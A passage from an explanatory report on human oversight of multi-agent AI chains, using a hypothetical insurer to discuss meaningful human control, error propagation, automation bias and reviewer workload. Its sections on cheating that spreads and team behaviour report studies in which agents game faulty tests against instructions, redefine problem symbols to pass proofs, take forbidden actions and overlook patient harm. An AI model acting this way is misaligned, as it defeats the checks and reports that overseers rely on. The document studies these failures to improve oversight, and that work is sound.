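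Sun and colleagues also took 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, and replayed them in different ways. Restoring the full requirement cut forbidden actions from 85.2 percent to zero. Telling the acting agent to check its authorisation cut them to 1.6 percent, although the hand-offs were as damaged as before. A harmless result is therefore weak evidence that a purpose was passed along the chain intact. The tasks were synthetic, and the acting agents' basic instructions let them treat caveats as non-binding, so the percentages do not estimate how often ordinary chains fail.

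Part of the remedy is to write each summary from the original material. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), chains of eight agents played small games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less this way than when a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history. In the games where this loss was largest, letting each note's writer read the full record of earlier games recovered 70 to 82 percent of it, with notes of the same length. Those agents had to discover the rules themselves, whereas the insurer's orchestrator received its purpose in writing and could have passed it on.

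Access controls would not have caught the mistake either, because the insurer's fifth sub-agent had every permission it needed to send the letter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an orchestrator may pass on only part of a task, so that a sub-agent uses valid credentials to do something no longer tied to what the user authorised.

### Four properties of the system

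*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can work on. It illustrates the properties with automated cars and with software that scores job interviews.

The system should have an explicit domain of situations in which it ought to operate, and it should stay within that domain. Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions that an automated car can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical limits. For example, an insurer might decide that its chain should never refuse a claim from a family whose home is uninhabitable, even if the agents could judge such claims accurately.

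People and agents should also have a compatible understanding of the task, each other's abilities and who is in charge. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the software need to use the same definition of "competence". At the insurer, the word "gradual" causes trouble because the manager takes it to imply neglect, while the second sub-agent treats it as only a length of time.

The next property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A hiring manager with the final say has authority, but if she only signs off on the software's recommendations, she lacks the ability to use it.

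Finally, explicit links should connect the agents' actions to human decisions. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and someone who starts from an outcome should be able to find the human decisions that led to it easily. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition, which does not require anyone to record the connection.

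### Four conditions for the overseer

A well-designed system still needs a person who can use it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How the insurer's officer could lack it |
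|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that would make a relevant difference | She clicks "hold", but the letter goes out with the next batch |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do about it | She sees "refused, gradual damage" and no plumber's report |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course and follow through | After 300 similar refusals, she can no longer concentrate |
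| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due | Her bonus depends on how fast she clears the queue |

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a choice that only seems to influence the system. Examples are a broken stop button and an override that the organisation ignores by default. An unattractive choice, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as a real option.

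An overseer's lack of self-control may not be their fault. If watching a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job makes the oversight ineffective. The job also affects the overseer's intentions. A duty to explain decisions can make people more careful, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may let through outputs they know are wrong.

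According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. An officer who notices a mistaken refusal and could stop it, but lets it go, is therefore fully responsible but ineffective as a safeguard. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting.

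### Control with nobody present

A chain could satisfy the tracking condition while every human involved is asleep. If the agents acted faithfully on the manager's purposes, their overnight refusals would follow her reasons as closely as their daytime ones. Some people think this shows that the condition is too weak. Critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro have insisted that an operator must make a decision close in time to each attack.

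Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that control in the moral sense does not require a person to be near the effect in time or space. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if road builders give it a lane separate from them. Similarly, the insurer could use a fixed rule to send every claim involving a concealed pipe to an officer.

They do not accept the legal argument that commanders keep enough control over an autonomous weapon by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. They reply that commanders would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its software and the conditions on the battlefield, and that a rule requiring these judgments does not make commanders able to make them.

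This is harder with agents than with human staff. Employees learn an organisation's purposes through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues point out that agents have no comparable professional formation, so people have to write down the distal reasons before the run. Because no such document will be complete, they want it to state when an agent must hand a case back to a person, and they want people to revise it after inspecting what the agents did.

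The objection shows that tracking doesn't need a person present. But the condition also requires that tracking be demonstrable, and the standard of proof is higher when no one is there. The insurer has no proof checker like the one in the Fermat run, so it would have to vary the facts of real claims to show that its chain responds to what matters.

### A responsible person without influence

Tracing looks easy to fake. An insurer could appoint a "head of agent accountability", give her the technical documentation and tell her that she will take the blame. She then meets both parts of the condition as worded, because she understands what the chain can do and that others will hold her to account. But her appointment protects nobody if she can't change an instruction or stop a letter.

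Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently didn't intend this. They write that tracing is more than a way to find someone to blame after an accident, and that it requires individuals who are "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes, but their formal definition includes neither word. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues fill the gap by holding that a person with no authority over the chain should carry no responsibility for it. Sterz and colleagues' requirement of causal power also excludes the powerless appointee.

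An experiment suggests that such an appointment may also weaken a person's sense of responsibility for the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These feelings after the event don't establish who would have prevented a crash. Given this objection, tracing isn't a sufficient test on its own, and anyone who uses it should also ask what the named person could have changed.

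### Whose reasons count

Suppose the insurer's executives want to cut payments by a tenth and tell the chain to find grounds for refusing valid claims. If the chain does so, it is responding precisely to their reasons, and it would stop if they changed their minds.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, such a chain can be under meaningful human control. They say the same of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. The commander is culpable because they have this control, but having it does not make the attack right.

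The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, whose argument Baum and colleagues take up, disagrees. He holds that meaningful control requires a system to track normative reasons, which count for or against an act, rather than motivating reasons, which move someone to act. The wish to save money moves the executives, but the customer's contract is a normative reason to pay her whether they care about it or not, so their chain fails Veluwenkamp's standard.

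His position raises a problem about responsibility. Some moral theories treat whatever makes the world better as a reason for everyone. If the reason to pay a valid claim is of this kind, it applies equally to the manager, the engineer and the regulator. A chain could track that reason perfectly, and nobody could tell from this whose reason it was following or who is responsible.

Baum and colleagues reply that these reasons come with roles. The manager has a duty to treat claims fairly because she is the claims manager, even if fairness ultimately matters to everyone. They concede that this limits their account to cases where someone occupies such a role. A simpler reply is to use only tracing, not tracking, to identify the responsible person. This is enough for checking a chain, because an auditor can check separately whether the agents follow the right considerations and who is responsible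 for them.

The executives' case still matters to the auditor, because their chain would pass a test against their instructions alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a better test in discussing automated cars, which they say should follow the traffic rules society has set, not a driver's private interpretation of them. For the insurer, the equivalent rules are the customer's contract and insurance law.

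### Six questions for any chain

A supervisor or auditor can check these conditions by asking six questions, without knowing the philosophy behind them. The insurer's chain, as described so far, does badly on those questions.

1. If a fact that ought to matter were different, would the outcome be different? This is the factual half of tracking. The insurer's chain refuses the claim wherever the pipe is.
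2. If the purpose changed, would the agents further down the chain act differently? This tests for distal reasons and for compatible pictures of the task. The second sub-agent never received the manager's purpose, and someone should also check that purpose against the contract and the law.
3. Which cases must the chain leave to a person, and what makes it stop when it meets one? The question comes from the requirement of an explicit moral domain. The manager named such a case, but nothing in the chain recognised it.
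4. Starting from one bad outcome, can someone find a person who knew what the chain could get wrong and knew that they would answer for it? This combines tracing with the backward link. At the insurer, the engineer had the knowledge and the manager had the responsibility.
5. Could that person have changed the outcome with the evidence, time, attention and authority they had? The question covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and it exposes the powerless appointee. The manager had one line of evidence and at most eleven minutes.
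6. What would it cost that person to stop the chain? This is a question about fitting intentions. An officer who loses part of her bonus for each letter she holds has a reason to let a doubtful one go.

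## Finding where decisions are made in a chain and how errors travel through it

To answer those six questions, an auditor needs a map of the chain that shows what each agent passed on, to which agent, and what the receiving agent could do with it. The map also shows how a mistake at one step reaches the customer.

To make counting easier, suppose the insurer has replaced its orchestrator and five sub-agents with a simpler chain of four agents. An intake agent reads the customer's documents and writes a summary. An assessment agent compares the summary with the policy and estimates the cost of the damage. A decision agent chooses whether to pay in full, pay in part or refuse. A payment agent sends the money or a refusal letter. The decision agent can also consult a file of settled claims, to which the system adds each new decision. The insurer now puts motor claims through the chain too,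 which brings the total to 2,000 claims a day. About 100 of them involve high-stakes decisions that are hard to reverse, for example because a family can't go home until the insurer pays for repairs.

### Drawing the map

The map is a graph in which each point is an agent, a person, an ordinary program or a shared file, and each arrow is a hand-off. The auditor should draw it from the logs of real claims, because design documents show only the intended route. Twenty ordinary claims and twenty that led to complaints would be a reasonable start.

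1. Begin with the outcome, such as the letter, and work backwards to everything that fed into it. Include shared files, since one agent can influence another through a file without ever sending it a message.
2. Use different arrows for instructions and for information. The claims manager instructs all four agents but never handles a claim. The plumber's report should only inform them. If a sentence in an uploaded document can change what an agent does, the document needs an instruction arrow as well.
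3. Write on each hand-off the authority that goes with it: which systems the receiver can use, up to what sum, for how long, and whether it may pass that authority on.
4. Compare what the sender knew with what the receiver got, and list the difference.
5. Mark every irreversible step, meaning one whose effects the insurer can't undo at acceptable cost, and note how much time passes before the chain reaches it.
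6. Write beside each agent which model it runs on.

For the insurer, the middle steps of this procedure might produce the following table.

| Hand-off | Authority the receiver has | What drops out | Can the insurer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to intake | Read the claim file | Nothing | Yes |
| Intake to assessment | Read the policy and price lists | The photographs, the plumber's wording, the pipe's location | Yes, until a later agent acts on it |
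| Assessment to decision | Settle claims up to 20,000 euros | Doubts about the policy wording and the cost | Yes |
| Decision to payment | Move money and write to customers | All the reasons except a one-line code | Only until the money or letter goes out; after that, hardly at all for the 100 high-stakes claims |
| Decision to the file of settled claims | Influence later decisions | Whether anyone checked the decision | Only by finding every later claim that relied on it |

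In this chain, agents with more authority receive less information, so the agent that can move money has the least information about why it should. Designers have a reason to limit what agents pass on, which is to save tokens. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, partly because several agents need copies of the same background. Passing on the whole file each time would use even more. An auditor should therefore expect omissions and ask which of them could change an outcome.

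### How authority and accountability should pass

The table records what passes at each hand-off. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind give the fullest proposal for what should pass. They treat delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work. They rate tasks on eleven attributes, and three matter most for the map: how bad a failure would be, how easily someone can undo the task's effects, and how easily someone can check the result. Because an email can't be taken back once it is sent, they would put stricter limits on an agent that sends emails than on one that drafts them.

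An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. At the insurer, the decision agent would give the payment agent permission to pay one amount to one customer, instead of the general access to money and mail shown in the table. This would limit the damage a fault in the payment agent could do.

Under the proposal, each agent is accountable to the one that delegated work to it. Suppose agent A delegates a task to B, and B delegates part of it to C. A has no agreement with C and often can't observe it. B checks C's work, signs a report on it and answers to A for the whole result, without being able to blame C. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C properly. The insurer would be in A's position if its assessment agent bought repair estimates from another company's agent.

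A signed report establishes who vouched for the work, but not that the work was right. A also can't tell what B left out from a line such as "quality score: 0.87", an example from Tomašev and colleagues. The hand-off experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that such omissions matter, since the agents often passed on that an approval was missing but not how important that was.

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Today's models comply with almost anything that doesn't break a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through several agents unchallenged. They propose building agents that stop and query an instruction when it is permissible but ambiguous in context. For long chains, they add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must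 either take on full liability for everything further down or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority. An agent has no money to pay damages, so in practice a company would have to cover the liability if the agent took it on. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, which would give an auditor most of the map of the chain without extra work.

All this is a design proposal, and much of it concerns open markets where unfamiliar agents bid for work. The insurer can use the parts about permissions, records and firebreaks without the rest.

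### Decisions hidden upstream

One point on the insurer's map is labelled "decision agent", but the outcome may be settled before a claim reaches it. The EU's highest court dealt with a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that gives lenders a score predicting how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court's papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then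 asked the EU court for an interpretation.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it produced only a number. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

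The judges also noted that the opposite reading would leave the woman without an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

The ruling depends on how lenders behave. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that lenders' refusals were nearly automatic. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* adds that the case went back to the German court to establish whether the score had in fact played a determining role. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only one of several considerations at another.

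The insurer can look for the same pattern by counting how often the agents agree. If the decision agent follows the assessment agent's finding on 98 claims out of 100, this suggests that the assessment agent decides, but doesn't prove it, because two competent agents judging mostly clear cases would also agree nearly every time. For a better test, the auditor takes 50 claims that the assessment agent found to be covered, changes that finding to "not covered", leaves everything else as it was and reruns the decision agent. If the decision agent refuses all 50, it is only passing on a decision made earlier. She can then repeat the test one step earlier by changing a phrase in the intake agent's summary.

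On the water-damage claim, this search would end at intake, with the phrase "long-standing leak". On a motor claim, it might end at the cost estimate, so the auditor should repeat the search for each common type of claim.

The gap in legal protection arose because SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies. The insurer runs all four agents and holds all the records, so it could explain its refusals if it tracked where they came from.

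### How small errors add up

Suppose the insurer tests each agent separately and finds that, given correct input, it does its own step properly 97% of the time. Suppose also that the agents' mistakes are independent of each other and that no agent repairs an earlier one's mistake. The chance that all four steps are right is then

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

so about 11.5% of claims end wrongly. That is about 230 of the 2,000 claims a day, including 11 or 12 of the 100 high-stakes ones if those are no harder than the rest. Longer chains do worse. With ten such steps, 26% of claims would go wrong. To keep a four-agent chain below 1%, the insurer would need each agent to be right about 99.75% of the time.

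Where an error starts affects who can find it. Of the roughly 230 errors, about 60 begin at intake, 58 at assessment, 56 at the decision and 55 at payment. An officer who compares each decision with the assessment agent's finding can catch only the 56 that begin with the decision agent. In the 118 that begin earlier, the decision follows correctly from a wrong finding.

The figure of 230 is a planning estimate. Some mistakes are harmless, such as a misspelt name in a summary, and a later agent will sometimes detect a mismatch between an invoice and an estimate. Independence is the weakest assumption.

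### Errors that agents share

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which this happened. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. When a group of agents was free to make anything impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

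Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because their backgrounds will differ, but different backgrounds may not be enough. In the driving experiments of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), many agents on the same model could respond the same way to a shared forecast about other drivers, even when their personal histories differed.

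For the insurer, shared weaknesses may lower the number of wrong outcomes. If the four agents each fail on 60 claims, 60 claims go wrong when they all fail on the same ones, and 240 go wrong when no two agents fail on the same claim.

The harm to the insurer's checks is much greater. Suppose it adds a fifth agent to check finished claims, and this agent misses 3% of mistakes, whichever agent made them. About 7 of the 230 wrong outcomes get through. If the checker runs on the same model as the others and reads ambiguous phrases the same way, it might miss half and let 115 through. A checker that runs on another model, or reads the plumber's report for itself, is more likely to fail on different claims from the other agents.

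Shared errors also occur together. An agent can score 97% over a year by getting every claim of one kind wrong, if that kind makes up 3% of the year's claims. After a storm, it might make up 20% of a day's 2,000 claims, and the agent would get all 400 wrong in the same direction. If its errors were independent, it would rarely make more than 80 in a day. Overseers can't see this risk from the average accuracy. Tomašev and colleagues call heavy reliance on a few underlying models "cognitive monoculture" and list it among the threats to whole networks of agents.

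### Checks that no agent makes

Multiplying error rates also assumes that an agent works as well in a team as it does alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that agents trained to behave well individually can act badly as a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

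In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which alone brought the average across all 100 patients to $1,080. Each run therefore showed which goal the agents gave up.

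In some runs, a single agent did the task. In others, a project manager agent split it into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coder agents, who couldn't message each other. All nine agents in a run used the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps between 12 and 17. A company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from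 a team's results on a different task.

The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 after statistical adjustment for these behaviours, so the behaviours explain about 84% of it. Each coder followed instructions and kept to its own module, and none was assigned the safety of the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after studies of bystanders who fail to help when others are present.

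The explanation is less certain for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The model that labelled the sepsis transcripts was also told how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. All five models came from one company.

Adding reviews of each module did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most dependable remedy was for the project manager to write a safety specification for everyone and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This combination brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. It also helped on the recommender, although Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short.

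None of the insurer's four agents has the job of checking whether the customer got the right answer. If the assessment agent notices something odd in a summary, it may treat the problem as the intake agent's responsibility. The auditor should record on the map who is responsible for the overall outcome of each claim, and treat a missing entry as a fault in the chain.

### Facts that arrive too late

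Drawing the map means comparing what one agent sent with what the next one received, and logs can be misleading about this. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested teams in which each agent served a different person and all of them shared a resource, such as a budget or a clinic's calendar. In one set of scenarios, personal assistants filled in a group food order or booking while one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

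In 94 to 99% of completed runs, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, so an auditor who checked only for sent messages would have found almost nothing wrong. But the request was in that agent's context, the text a model can draw on when it acts, in only 47 to 67% of completed runs. The order met the request in 56 to 68% of runs when the request was in context, and in 19 to 36% when it was missing.

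Software can fix part of this. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages. This fixed 73% of the failures with Claude Opus 5 and 62% with Claude Sonnet 5. Rerunning the episodes without the block fixed 46% and 30%, respectively.

An agent can also have the facts and not use them. In the clinic scenarios, some patients explained over several calls why they needed an urgent appointment. When Opus 5 teams failed to book these patients in time, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact 57% of the time. Anthropic found something similar in groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time.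 Groups running on the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

In Paliskara and colleagues' study, the agents served people who wanted different things. The insurer's agents all work for the insurer, so the study's percentages don't apply to them. The auditor should still use the study's method, which is to reconstruct the information available to an agent when it acted.

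### Cheating that spreads

The errors so far each affected one claim or one kind of claim, but agents can also learn bad practice from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. It also received instructions not to use any trick to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. Some agents wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. This is reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

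Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, where an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after being told in a single sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests.

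Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well. They could still see code that worked in the record. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

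Far fewer agents cheated when a warning came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which no one planted the first cheat. An agent in a team proving theorems found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem to make the statement trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques.

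Cheating doesn't always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated on a new problem, not much more than the 32% among agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat.

The insurer's file of settled claims resembles Vaid's record. It shows the decision agent how others decided earlier claims and that those decisions weren't reversed. If one mistaken refusal over a hidden leak enters the file, later refusals may cite it. Vaid studied deliberate rule-breaking and didn't test whether honest mistakes spread in the same way, but the file would likewise supply a method and a sign of approval.

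### Which hand-offs deserve a person's attention

The insurer can't have a person at every hand-off, so it has to rank them. It can roughly estimate the value of a check at each one by multiplying the number of claims that pass through, the chance that a claim contains an error by then, the chance that no later step will catch the error, and the harm if it reaches the customer. The insurer will have to guess some of these, but even rough guesses clearly show which hand-offs most need a check.

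The handoff from customer to intake ranks low because no information has been lost yet and the insurer can undo everything that has happened. The handoff from intake to assessment ranks high for claims that depend on the wording of a report. The auditor's reruns show that a phrase there can decide the outcome. The later agents don't receive the original wording and can't recover it. If they also run on the intake agent's model, they may not even detect anything odd in the summary.

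The step from assessment to decision ranks lower than its name suggests. If the decision agent nearly always follows the finding it receives, a person reviewing that step sees the same limited evidence as the agent and could do more one step earlier.

An entry in the file of settled claims ranks high, even though it moves no money and affects no customer that day, because one wrong entry can influence many later claims and because Vaid's results suggest that a correction works much less well after acceptance than before it. Few entries need to go in, so the insurer could stop adding them automatically and have a person choose them.

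The hand-off from decision to payment is the last point at which anyone can prevent harm, and harm from the 100 high-stakes claims is hard to repair. Any of three agents could have made a mistake by then, so on the figures above about nine of those 100 decisions are wrong each day. A person at this hand-off would have to pick them out from correct decisions that look much the same, and how many she finds depends on how long she can spend on each decision.

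## Working out how much one person can supervise

Suppose the insurer employs three reviewers, each of whom can spend about five hours of a seven-hour working day checking claims. Together they have 15 hours a day. If they look at all 2,000 claims, they have 27 seconds for each. If they spend six minutes on each claim, long enough to compare the plumber's report and the photographs with the policy, they can review 150, leaving 1,850 unchecked.

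This arithmetic assumes that attention stays constant, so that the last claim of the day gets the same care as the first. Since the Second World War, human factors researchers have found several reasons to doubt that.

### Watching for rare errors

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had an obvious reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and had to report an occasional double step. The research review *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this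 drop the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

People also detect fewer targets when the harmless events around those targets come quickly. A reviewer who spends 27 seconds on each claim sees 133 an hour, compared with ten an hour at six minutes each. Rare targets are harder to catch too. About one decision in eleven is now wrong when it reaches the payment agent, so the faster reviewer sees a wrong one every five minutes. If the insurer improved its agents until only one decision in 100 was wrong, she would see a wrong one every 45 minutes and would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

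In many experiments on the decrement, participants could still tell targets from non-targets late in a session but wanted stronger evidence before they reported one, perhaps because they had learned how seldom targets appeared. Likewise, an officer who has found 200 refusals in a row to be sound may let through a doubtful one that she would have held at nine in the morning. People do seem to lose the ability to tell targets from non-targets when the task is very demanding, for example when targets are hard to distinguish, events come fast and the work relies heavily on memory. Checking a claim against a policy in 27 seconds arguably has all three features.

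Most of these experiments used simple lights and sounds, and results for complicated tasks conflict. In one study, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people who monitored between six and 36 sources for several hours showed little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Reading a claim is more absorbing than watching a pointer, and a reviewer can pause between claims. The insurer therefore shouldn't build its rota around the half-hour figure, but it should find out whether its reviewers catch fewer errors as the day goes on. Mackworth found that breaks, shorter spells of work and feedback all helped.

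### Trusting a system that is usually right

A fully alert reviewer may still check too little because the chain is nearly always right. Researchers call this complacency. Automation bias, a related problem, takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, she follows a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crew did when they fired on the Tornado. An officer at the insurer makes the first error if she overlooks a fraudulent invoice that the agents passed, and the second if she approves their refusal of a valid claim.

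Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Both experts and novices were complacent, and simple practice did not eliminate the complacency. Automation bias also affected both groups, in teams as well as individually, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

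Given these results, a memo telling the reviewers to stay sceptical is unlikely to do much, and a second reviewer who sees the same recommendation may make the same mistake. An officer who answers customers' calls while refusals scroll past is in the situation where researchers found complacency. The insurer would do better to give her fewer claims and nothing else to do while she reviews them.

### Skills that fade

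Long-term supervision brings a different difficulty. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually including taking over when the machine fails. Her examples came from process plants and flight decks.

An operator who only monitors loses the skill to take over, because physical skills deteriorate without use and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information. Takeovers also call for more skill than ordinary operation, because they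 tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong.

If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person supervising it cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. She can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

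In 1983 there was already some concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The insurer could be relying on its claims manager in the same way. She handled claims for years before the agents arrived, so she knows that a leak under a floor can run for months unseen. A successor who has only ever approved or held refusals may not know this. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Her argument is based on other people's studies, and her paper contains no new experiment.

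*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and puts it more strongly: "oversight degrades the overseer." People who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, they get less practice at the work they are judging. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, a tired user's quick approval counts as a success, and the agents may come to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

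Decades of experiments support the claim that people monitor reliable automation badly. The claim that supervising agents erodes a person's skill over months or years has weaker support, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show whether a claims officer would catch fewer wrong refusals. They also rely on programmers' own accounts of boredom and lost concentration, which can't show how much performance fell.

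They consider the objection that such effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons why adapting might be difficult, but not proof that people will fail to adapt.

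The case that relying on AI erodes overseers' skills is strong enough to justify a small precaution, but not to estimate how much skill they lose. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. If each of the insurer's three reviewers spent half an hour a day settling claims by hand, together they would review 135 claims instead of 150.

### The fan-out formula

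Robotics researchers have tried to calculate how many machines one person can run, a number they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. (They call this "interaction effort", because much of it is thinking.) Then

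agents per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

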